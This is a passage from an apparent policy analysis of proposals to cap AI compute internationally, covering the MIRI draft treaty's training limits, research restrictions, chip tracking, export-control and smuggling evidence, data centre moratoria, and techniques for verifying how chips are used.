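The minimum size of cluster that inspectors must watch would also fall. Scher and colleagues estimate that it would shrink threefold each year at the historical rate of algorithmic progress. Starting from 16 H100-equivalents, it would drop below a single H100 in about two and a half years. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

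Regulators would also have to know g. If they lowered the limit threefold each year while efficiency improved tenfold, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If they lowered it faster than efficiency improved, they would ban many harmless models. A falling limit can therefore delay superintelligence by a few years, but it cannot support the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary.

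### Restricting research

The alternative is to reduce g. For a hundredfold margin to last 20 years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26% a year. Restrictions would have to slow progress to that rate from a several-fold improvement each year.

Article VIII of the MIRI draft would restrict four kinds of research: training methods that significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs, methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the thresholds, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. An international office would classify each restricted activity as controlled, meaning researchers could continue it under monitoring, or as prohibited. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance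 AI's general abilities.

Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of progress at the historical rate. They also want the power to restrict approaches other than today's neural networks, which might need far less compute.

Under Article IX, which covers enforcement, each country would set up an agency to keep in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports from people who had accidentally discovered something restricted. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspections of medium-sized training runs would provide a further check, because an unfamiliar technique in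 an approved run would suggest forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary because AI improves through both compute and algorithms, and limiting one leaves the other unrestricted. One precedent they cite is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes American information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private researcher discovers it. Another is the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

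These precedents covered narrower subjects. It is also unclear whether secrecy by default is compatible with American protections for free speech. The government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to describe how a hydrogen bomb works, before the Supreme Court could decide. The boundary between general and applied research is especially hard to draw in AI. Researchers designed the Transformer for machine translation, an application that Article VIII would presumably allow. If the most important innovations show their full value only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, officials would often be unable to tell whether a small experiment was general or applied research. They would probably either miss important work or prohibit a lot of harmless work.

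Another objection is that a state able to question scientists and follow their careers could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of their agreement. They answer that superintelligence would be worse because it might give unrivalled power to whoever controlled it, which at present could be between one and ten people at a private company. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and conduct extensive surveillance, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and joint international control as safeguards. The comparison is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doubts that it is coming would see only the new surveillance. Such safeguards are also weakest in the countries where abuse is most likely.

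Enforcement depends on how many people can do the restricted work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A state that recruited many of them for a secret project would struggle to hide it, and the draft offers whistleblowers protection and asylum. Most researchers would also obey the law, if only to keep their careers. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people with ordinary hardware could pursue a different approach to AI without attracting attention. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified programmes, even if those programmes break no rules.

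The restrictions could still slow progress considerably, because much of it has come from open publication and well-funded teams. They would work far less well against AI systems that do research, because officials can interview a few thousand people about their work, but anyone with the chips to run such a system could start thousands of copies overnight.

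## Limits on chips, clusters and data centre construction

Training thresholds and research restrictions work only if officials know what people are doing with their chips and their time. A hardware limit restricts what an owner can do, whatever the owner declares. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100 chips would take about 400 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so someone with only those chips cannot train a frontier-sized model even in secret. The MIRI draft therefore adds hardware limits to its cap on training. Article V covers existing chips, and Article VI covers chips not yet made.

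### Locating existing chips

The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on the same task over any network. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that. They note that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

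Each government would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into a site declared to the coalition's technical body, and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction, so an owner could not take chips off the register and keep them.

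Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as they accepted monitoring. A university or small company with 50 chips might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use its power to take private property for public purposes, but it would have to pay compensation.

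Larger clusters are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The draft's limit of 16 is well below that. Domestic authorities would mainly be responsible for finding such small clusters, since they can demand reports from owners, study sales records and interview the technicians who build data centres.

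That works only if the government wants to find the chips. Barnett warns that states expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips, and that states may be unwilling to include chips in sensitive military data centres in the tracking. Even an honest government might then struggle to convince its rivals that it wasn't hiding any. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which governments would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 within another 30, and smaller ones later. This would spread out the inspectors' work but give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller clusters.

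Scher and colleagues reject the cheaper plan of tracking only new chips. New chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power, but they argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share. If governments found 99% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in May 2026, the missing 1% would be 200,000. Assembled in one cluster and run at 50% utilisation, these could perform 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. A cluster that large would be easy to detect, so the missing chips would more likely be scattered over many small sites, where they are harder to use together.

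### Tracking new chips

Article VI would require monitoring of AI chips from the factories that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, through testing, packaging, assembly and sale, to installation at a declared site. A factory that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because so few companies make the critical parts, although they acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain. They expect little disruption to other products, since an AI chip's large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices let inspectors distinguish it from a phone chip.

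Members could normally buy chips from one another. Sales to outsiders would normally be refused, though outsiders could still rent computing from monitored sites in member countries. Chipmaking equipment would face stricter rules, and even a sale between members would need the consent of the whole Executive Council. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then leave with factories that can produce chips for many years, far longer than any single chip stays useful.

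The Executive Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips, allowing enough for replacements and modest growth. The cap is meant to lengthen the time a country would need to build superintelligence after leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that this time could be short while large numbers of chips exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others much longer to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning so that people can keep using today's AI.

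### Pooling small clusters

Sixteen H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each and 50% utilisation perform 8 × 10^15 FLOP a second, so they would take about 14 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require permission. Reaching the prohibited level of 10^24 FLOP would take four years, by which time the chips would be nearly obsolete. At the 8-bit precision that Scher and colleagues assume, both times would be about half as long. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is easier to break, since an unmonitored cluster of this size would reach it in under five months.

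A developer with several such clusters could try to make them work together. These are the times if pooling caused no loss of speed:

| Hardware | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cluster (16 H100s) | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 10 clusters (160 H100s) | 35 hours | 5 months | 40 years |
| 1,000 clusters (16,000 H100s) | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 5 months |

A thousand pooled clusters would reach the prohibited level in about a day and a half. The draft would make this illegal, because it counts chips that work on the same task as one cluster wherever they are. But the pooling would be hard to detect, because each site would look like a small cluster that needs no monitoring. At 2025 prices, the chips for a thousand clusters would cost about $500 million, but those for ten would cost only $5 million, which many companies could afford.

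Pooling chips across sites makes training less efficient, because the internet is much slower than the links between chips in a data centre. Newer methods let each site work alone for longer between exchanges of results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training worked with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used servers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is six times the level at which the MIRI draft requires permission, but only 6% of the level it prohibits and less than a thousandth of 10^26 FLOP. The run shows that scattered sites can train a medium-sized model, but not that they could train a frontier one. *Hardware-Level Governance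 of AI Compute* says it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier, but warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training by physical means.

Developers that join several large data centres with dedicated links pose less of a problem for the draft, because inspectors would already be at every site.

The draft limits memory in response to pooling. In most low-communication methods, each site holds a complete copy of the model and the extra numbers that training needs for every weight. A cap on a site's memory therefore caps the size of the model it can help to train, however many sites take part. Barnett thinks a memory limit for unmonitored clusters might be enough to deal with the problem. The draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes would still allow training of models with tens of billions of weights, so on its own it restricts model size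 much more than total computation. A lower limit would be more effective but would bring more universities and small businesses under inspection. New methods that divide a model between sites would weaken any memory limit.

In case a memory limit proves insufficient, Barnett suggests reducing the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He expects competent adversaries could evade the traffic checks. All three measures would also extend surveillance to people doing nothing dangerous.

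Mueller takes the most sceptical view in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, arguing that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This is persuasive about networks, because nobody can inspect all internet traffic, but less so about chips. A thousand hidden clusters would still need 16,000 AI processors, which are made in a small number of factories, and a government can track them before anybody connects them. Mueller's argument will get stronger if better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, since ten missing clusters are much easier to overlook than a thousand.

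### Export controls and smuggling

No country limits cluster size in the way the MIRI draft proposes. The nearest existing controls are American restrictions on selling AI chips to China, which began in 2022. They are meant to keep a rival behind and do not limit what companies in the United States can build. But they provide several years of evidence about how well a government can control where chips go.

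Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China within three months in 2025. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted there, says smugglers usually import the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia through a distributor or shell company. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

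American prosecutors have since brought larger cases. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office counts at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. The total amount smuggled is uncertain because charges may not lead to convictions, Rounds was promoting his own bill, and successful smugglers leave few records.

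How much this matters depends on the control's purpose. If the aim is to slow a rival's industry, a control that lets some chips through can still be worthwhile, because smuggled chips are expensive and their supply is unreliable. The MIRI draft has much less room for error. If one of those shipments of 10,000 chips consisted of H100s, a hidden data centre could use them to perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days and 10^26 in under eight months.

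Chinese companies could also get computing power more simply, by renting it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of AI chips as the United States restricted sales to China. Data centres there could serve Chinese customers remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited this, although they did not explicitly mention rented computing.

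A November 2026 rule explicitly covers remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. By the MIRI draft's conversion, this threshold equals about 758 H100s, or 47 times the draft's own cluster limit. At 50% utilisation, that many H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP.

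The rule counts linked data centres together, including sites that share resources or balance work over a network, so a company cannot avoid the threshold just by renting from several smaller buildings run as one, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also applies when a customer from another country uses the chips to train or provide models for a restricted company. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier must presume a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

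Export policy can also be relaxed quickly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for licences to sell certain chips to China and introduced case-by-case review. The November rule then tightened controls on rented computing and required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. A compute limit meant to last for decades would need a firmer legal basis than rules that the same administration changed twice within a year.

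### Chip registries and location checks

Chips are easier to smuggle when nobody tracks them after their first sale. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide chip registry that would record each change of owner and require checks on buyers' identities. They would combine it with export controls, production quotas and technical limits built into the hardware, because they think each measure would fail without the others. They compare the system to income tax, where employers withhold tax in advance and auditors look for evasion afterwards. They admit that some of the hardware modifications are not ready to use.

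This goes further than the MIRI draft, which requires a register only of chips in covered clusters. For chips outside those clusters, the draft calls for reasonable efforts by governments to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once officials have catalogued the clusters. But the arithmetic for ten pooled clusters suggests that even a few hundred unaccounted-for chips would matter, which is a reason to prefer the fuller registry.

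A registry entry can be false, so regulators also want to check where a chip is. Transformer describes one method in which a server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its signal puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It can show that a chip is still near Kuala Lumpur, for example, but not who is using it or for what. It also requires the owner to keep the chip connected and its software working. A chip that stops replying might be stolen or broken, and someone would have to visit the site to find out which.

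The main American proposal for such checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026 by 42 votes to none. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that this version did not require companies to install location tracking or remote shut-off, and let them count existing security practices towards compliance. Asianet Newsable, citing a press release from the House committee on China, describes the same bill as requiring location verification. The difference matters because a company could satisfy the weaker version with paperwork.

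By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, but the bill was not yet law. Its current text would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The same package includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The Match Act aims to restrict Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML. Under that act, American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on foreign companies directly. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) notes that the Trump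 administration had given feedback on the bills without endorsing them.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. The Senate has passed it and sent it to the House. Scher and colleagues also rely on whistleblowers to reveal hidden clusters, and whistleblowing may be the cheapest way to find sites too small to detect by satellite.

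Nvidia and other companies used to argue that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that Nvidia now requires smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can report the location of its processors for government audits. That requirement considerably weakens the technical objection, although software on customers' machines is much less demanding than a system that has to withstand a hostile state.

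The Chip Security Act would track American chips abroad but not at home, where many of the largest AI data centres are. An agreement to limit compute would need a register of chips in both places. Congress could fairly easily use the same technology to track domestic chips, but it would then be regulating American companies for reasons unrelated to smuggling.

### Moratoria on new data centres

A moratorium on building data centres is the simplest hardware limit to describe. Sanders's bill of March 2026 would impose one across the United States. In early 2026, legislators in New York, Georgia and several other states also introduced bills to pause construction.

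Most local campaigns against data centres are about electricity bills, water, noise and land, rather than superintelligence. People worried about electricity prices may be satisfied if the company builds its own power station or chooses another state, but neither change would satisfy people worried about superintelligence. The two groups can vote for the same pause and then disagree about when to lift it. A rule written to protect the power grid would probably set limits in megawatts and cover ordinary data storage, whereas a rule about AI would set limits on the computing capacity of a site's chips.

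A ban on data centre construction would only partly address AI risk, because existing chips would keep running. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it could use them all for one training run at 50% utilisation, the run would reach 10^26 FLOP in under a day and a half. Leahy and Alfour add that companies unable to build would put the money and staff into improving algorithms instead.

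Leahy and Alfour also expect that a national ban would lead American companies to move construction abroad, for example to the United Arab Emirates or China. Export controls would make it difficult to build in China, but under the November rule, companies headquartered in the United States can send chips to Malaysia or Brazil without the new licence if they file monthly reports. A developer that could not build in Virginia might therefore build in Malaysia, where American inspectors have less authority. The ban might still slow development for a while, because companies would need time to secure land and power connections for large sites abroad. Leahy and Alfour's larger objection is that a national ban would weaken the United States while China kept building.

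A moratorium on construction could be a useful first step if it covered many countries, because it would keep the stock of chips from growing while governments negotiate. It would also be easier to monitor than a cap on training, since satellites can detect the construction of large sites without access to anybody's computers. If only the United States stopped building, however, the chips intended for American sites would probably go to buyers elsewhere. A cap on chip production, which both the MIRI draft and Al Ramiah and colleagues include, avoids this problem because it limits the total number of new chips, wherever companies install them.

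## Verifying what the chips are used for

A government with a complete chip register would know how much computation each site could do, but not whether the site was serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had a similar problem. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors told the two apart by their neutron signatures (Help Net Security, *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, 2026). Chips have no such signature. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

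Those verification tools would have to work close to valuable model weights, customers' private messages and, at some sites, military projects. A country is unlikely to allow them unless its rival learns little more than whether the country is following the rules.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. Developers would keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would rerun parts of it to check whether the resulting weights matched the recorded fingerprints. Later designs also rely on recording everything and rerunning a sample, but many do the recording outside the chip.

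*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence of compliance by itself, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. However, many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested.

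### Checking one day's work

Suppose a company declares that a group of 128 H100s spent a day answering customers' questions with an approved model, but a rival government suspects that the chips were training a new one. At 50% utilisation, the group can perform about 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a day. One day of hidden training would matter little, but six months of it would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

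Verification starts with the company's own records. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, proposes a manifest that matches each stretch of recorded activity to a purpose, such as a reply to a customer or a file download. The manifest proves nothing by itself, but it commits the company to an account that other evidence can contradict. It reveals little if inspectors see only broad labels. Companies could keep such records with existing technology.

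Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, provide independent evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap would compute a hash, a short code that changes if the data change and can't be used to recover them. The rival government would receive only the hashes. If inspectors later asked the company for Tuesday's traffic, they could detect an invented version because its hash would not match the original.

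Neither side has to trust the other's electronics, because an optical splitter divides the light in a fibre and gives both sides the same signal. The company can therefore confirm that the tap sends only correct hashes. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can inspect. The device would also rewrite unused fields in network messages and change the messages' timing, since a company could hide information in either.

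Taps are already sold, and stock exchanges use them to record trading traffic. A version for governments that distrust each other exists only as a design so far, though Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Taps on a data centre's external cables cannot show everything that happens inside. They do not stop a secret training run, though they make it hard to get the results out of the building.

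Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips would make some secret training runs impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests giving groups of, for example, 128 chips fast internal links but very slow external ones. The slow links could still carry answers to customers, because even with 200 bytes of packaging around each word fragment, a million fragments a second need only 1.6 gigabits a second. Ordinary training across several groups requires the chips to exchange corrections to every weight. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, one exchange is 1,600 gigabits, which would take more than a minute over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, and a training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

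This measure reveals almost nothing, because nobody has to read the traffic. But it would not stop a group of chips from training a model on its own. The 128 chips in a group could perform 10^23 FLOP in 18 days, which is the MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model. Training methods that need less communication would also make the measure less effective.

Power meters and other sensors give a rough measure of how hard the chips worked, without revealing the content of the work. If a day's customer traffic should have taken 60% of the group's capacity and the meter readings imply about 90%, the company has to explain the difference. Baker and colleagues list calculating the expected figure as an open problem. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Hausenloy and Li had a version of Claude use readings of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to judge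 whether chips were training or running a model. Cankaya gives no error rate, and the task would be harder if the operator tried to deceive the sensors.

Inspectors could also make sure that no half-trained model remained in a machine. They would fill its memory with random data and then request pieces of that data, which the machine could return promptly only if the data had replaced everything else. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for a group's fast memory and hours for its storage drives. The method is at an early experimental stage.

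Repeating some of the computation gives the most precise evidence. Inspectors would choose hashes at random, and the company would send the original data to a sealed room in its own data centre. Cankaya's plan puts at least three small clusters there, one trusted by the company's side, one by the rival and one by a third party. Each cluster would rerun the model on the recorded question and compare the answers. Results would leave the room only if the clusters agreed, and if everything was in order, the inspectors would learn only which records had passed.

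Even an honest company might fail this test, because chips round their results and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. A tiny difference can change which word a language model outputs. Cankaya argues that a replay can match the original exactly if the company records the type of chip, the weights, the software, how it divided the work between chips and how many requests it processed together. So far, Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights.

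Practical trials began in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either project.

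All these devices depend on people to check that every cable passes through a tap, watch who enters, and occasionally take parts to a laboratory. Such inspections are possible now, though they reveal the layout of a site and who works there. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a broad set of simple checks would already make unapproved training extremely difficult to hide. Inspectors would work alongside employees, question them, and examine records and equipment.

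That is plausible for a company whose own government wants to enforce the rules. Cankaya assumes a much harder case, in which a government and all its companies cheat together. They could coach staff for interviews and falsify records, so the technical checks matter more between rival countries than within one country.

### On-chip mechanisms and Article VII

Some recent Nvidia chips, including the H100, offer confidential computing, which protects data during processing and lets an outsider check what software is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable today, at limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive, but expects highly sensitive work to require serious investment in security.

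Baker and colleagues think that on-chip features could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error, but that existing chips may be too insecure and need replacing. Cankaya doubts that two rival states can ever trust the same complex chip. Researchers have sabotaged chips by altering the impurities in the silicon without adding any circuits, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. China would have reason to distrust a monitoring feature designed by an American company.

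Some proposals would use chips to enforce an agreement as well as to check it. Under Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China, either government could eventually halt the chips in any data centre. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers critics of the plan by comparing its rules to those for controlled medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must register and accept inspections. The comparison works for registration and inspection but not for the power to halt chips, since foreign governments cannot close American pharmacies. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce the risk of abuse but make it easier for a violator's allies to block a response.

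Article VII of the MIRI draft covers how governments would verify chip use. They would rely on inspectors at first. Scher and colleagues would give the inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips while the coalition developed tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms. Better mechanisms would let owners use their chips for more purposes with fewer inspections.

Barnett expects that if states did not trust the monitoring, they would demand full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power is off. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, concludes in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the verification tools are not ready. A treaty meant only to stop new training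 would then cost as much as a shutdown.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

A large secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers. If 100 people knew about one, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 33%. The 2% is an invented figure, and the real one would be far lower in a country that punished informers' families. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but they cannot say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

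Interviewers rely on finding inconsistencies between people's accounts. Better lie detectors might help, though a government could easily abuse them. Whistleblowing and interviews can both be limited to narrow questions about compliance, so they need not expose a company's technical secrets.

Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without the other state's permission, and are likely to do so whatever a treaty says. Their evidence is harder to use, because third parties cannot easily check it and publishing it might expose the source.

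These methods need much less preparation than the technical ones. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could evade the technical methods until research advances substantially. The layers are less independent in a state that cheats as a matter of policy, because it could choose loyal staff, brief them for interviews and restrict access to the site all at once.

### How much cheating an agreement could tolerate

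If a share p of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n,

provided that a check always recognises a false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of exposing misreporting of 0.1%, however many records there are. But 0.1% of a large developer's compute is a lot. Of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, it would be 1,700, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in two weeks at 50% utilisation.

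The table therefore starts with the amount of secret training. For each amount, it shows how many H100s would have to run for a year at 50% utilisation to do it, and how many random checks would give a 95% chance of catching it in a fleet of OpenAI's size, if every record covered the same amount of computation.

| Secret training in a year | H100s needed | Share of 1.7 million | Checks needed in the year |
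|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 6 | 0.0004% | 800,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 63 | 0.004% | 80,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 630 | 0.04% | 8,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 6,300 | 0.4% | 800 |

Each time the limit falls tenfold, inspectors have to make ten times as many checks. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 220 a day, which an automated system could probably manage. False alarms may be a bigger obstacle. If technical faults caused one honest record in a thousand to fail, 80,000 checks a year at a single company would produce 80 false alarms. Cankaya points out that a cheat could pass off violations as malfunctions if malfunctions were common, but that treating every fault as a deliberate violation would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides would need to learn the typical faults in advance and agree on how to investigate them.

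Sampling also works only on computation that appears in the records. To detect unrecorded computation, inspectors would add up the activity they had verified and check whether the remaining chip time was enough for a violation. Power meters alone are too imprecise for this. A 1% error in a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents would leave 17,000 unexplained, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than a day and a half. An agreement with a low limit therefore also needs taps, recomputation and physical inspection.

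Perfect detection may be unnecessary, because inspectors need to catch a cheating state only once. Cheating is unattractive if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This argument is good when the gain is modest, but a government that believed superintelligence would give it permanent dominance might accept a high risk of exposure. Inspectors would also have to find the violation before training ended, since nobody could later prove that every copy of the model was gone.

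### Assurance and secrecy

An article in War on the Rocks argues that verification is partly a political problem, using the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963 as an example. The Soviet Union and the United States were discussing a ban on all tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors sent to investigate could also spy. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than figures from technical experts. The two sides had other disagreements too, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

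The article describes a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. To verify compliance, each side might want to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. That information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

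Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that some technologies make this trade-off worse. Missile silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A big AI cluster is as easy to see as a silo, but like a fermenter, it can be used for many purposes.

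War on the Rocks argues that AI that is better at detecting forbidden training is also better at extracting secrets from harmless-looking compliance data. A series of reports, combined with satellite images and job advertisements, might reveal a laboratory's development schedule. A rival could also store the data and analyse them with future models. If a government shares less in response, domestic opponents of the agreement can use the remaining uncertainty to demand more access.

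The network taps conceal the content of the traffic, but the number of hashes could still show how busy a site was, unless the taps sent them at a constant rate. In the sealed room, a rival's cluster could leak one bit of information each time it deliberately disagreed with the others. Cankaya would set a maximum number of disagreements, after which an investigation would begin.

The article requires any solution to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Nuclear researchers have built systems of this kind, such as CIVET, which analyses radiation readings from a warhead and gives inspectors only a yes or no. According to the article, it is still conjecture whether this can work for AI computation against a hostile state.

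Lawfare is more optimistic, because cryptography can prove that an agreed program run on private data gave the correct result, without revealing the data. The strongest version, a zero-knowledge proof, convinces a checker that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, and would make the sealed room unnecessary.

In November 2026, Anthropic's researchers and their collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the researchers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Producing the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. If a company had to prove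 only one request in 10,000, this would add less than 1% to its computing costs.

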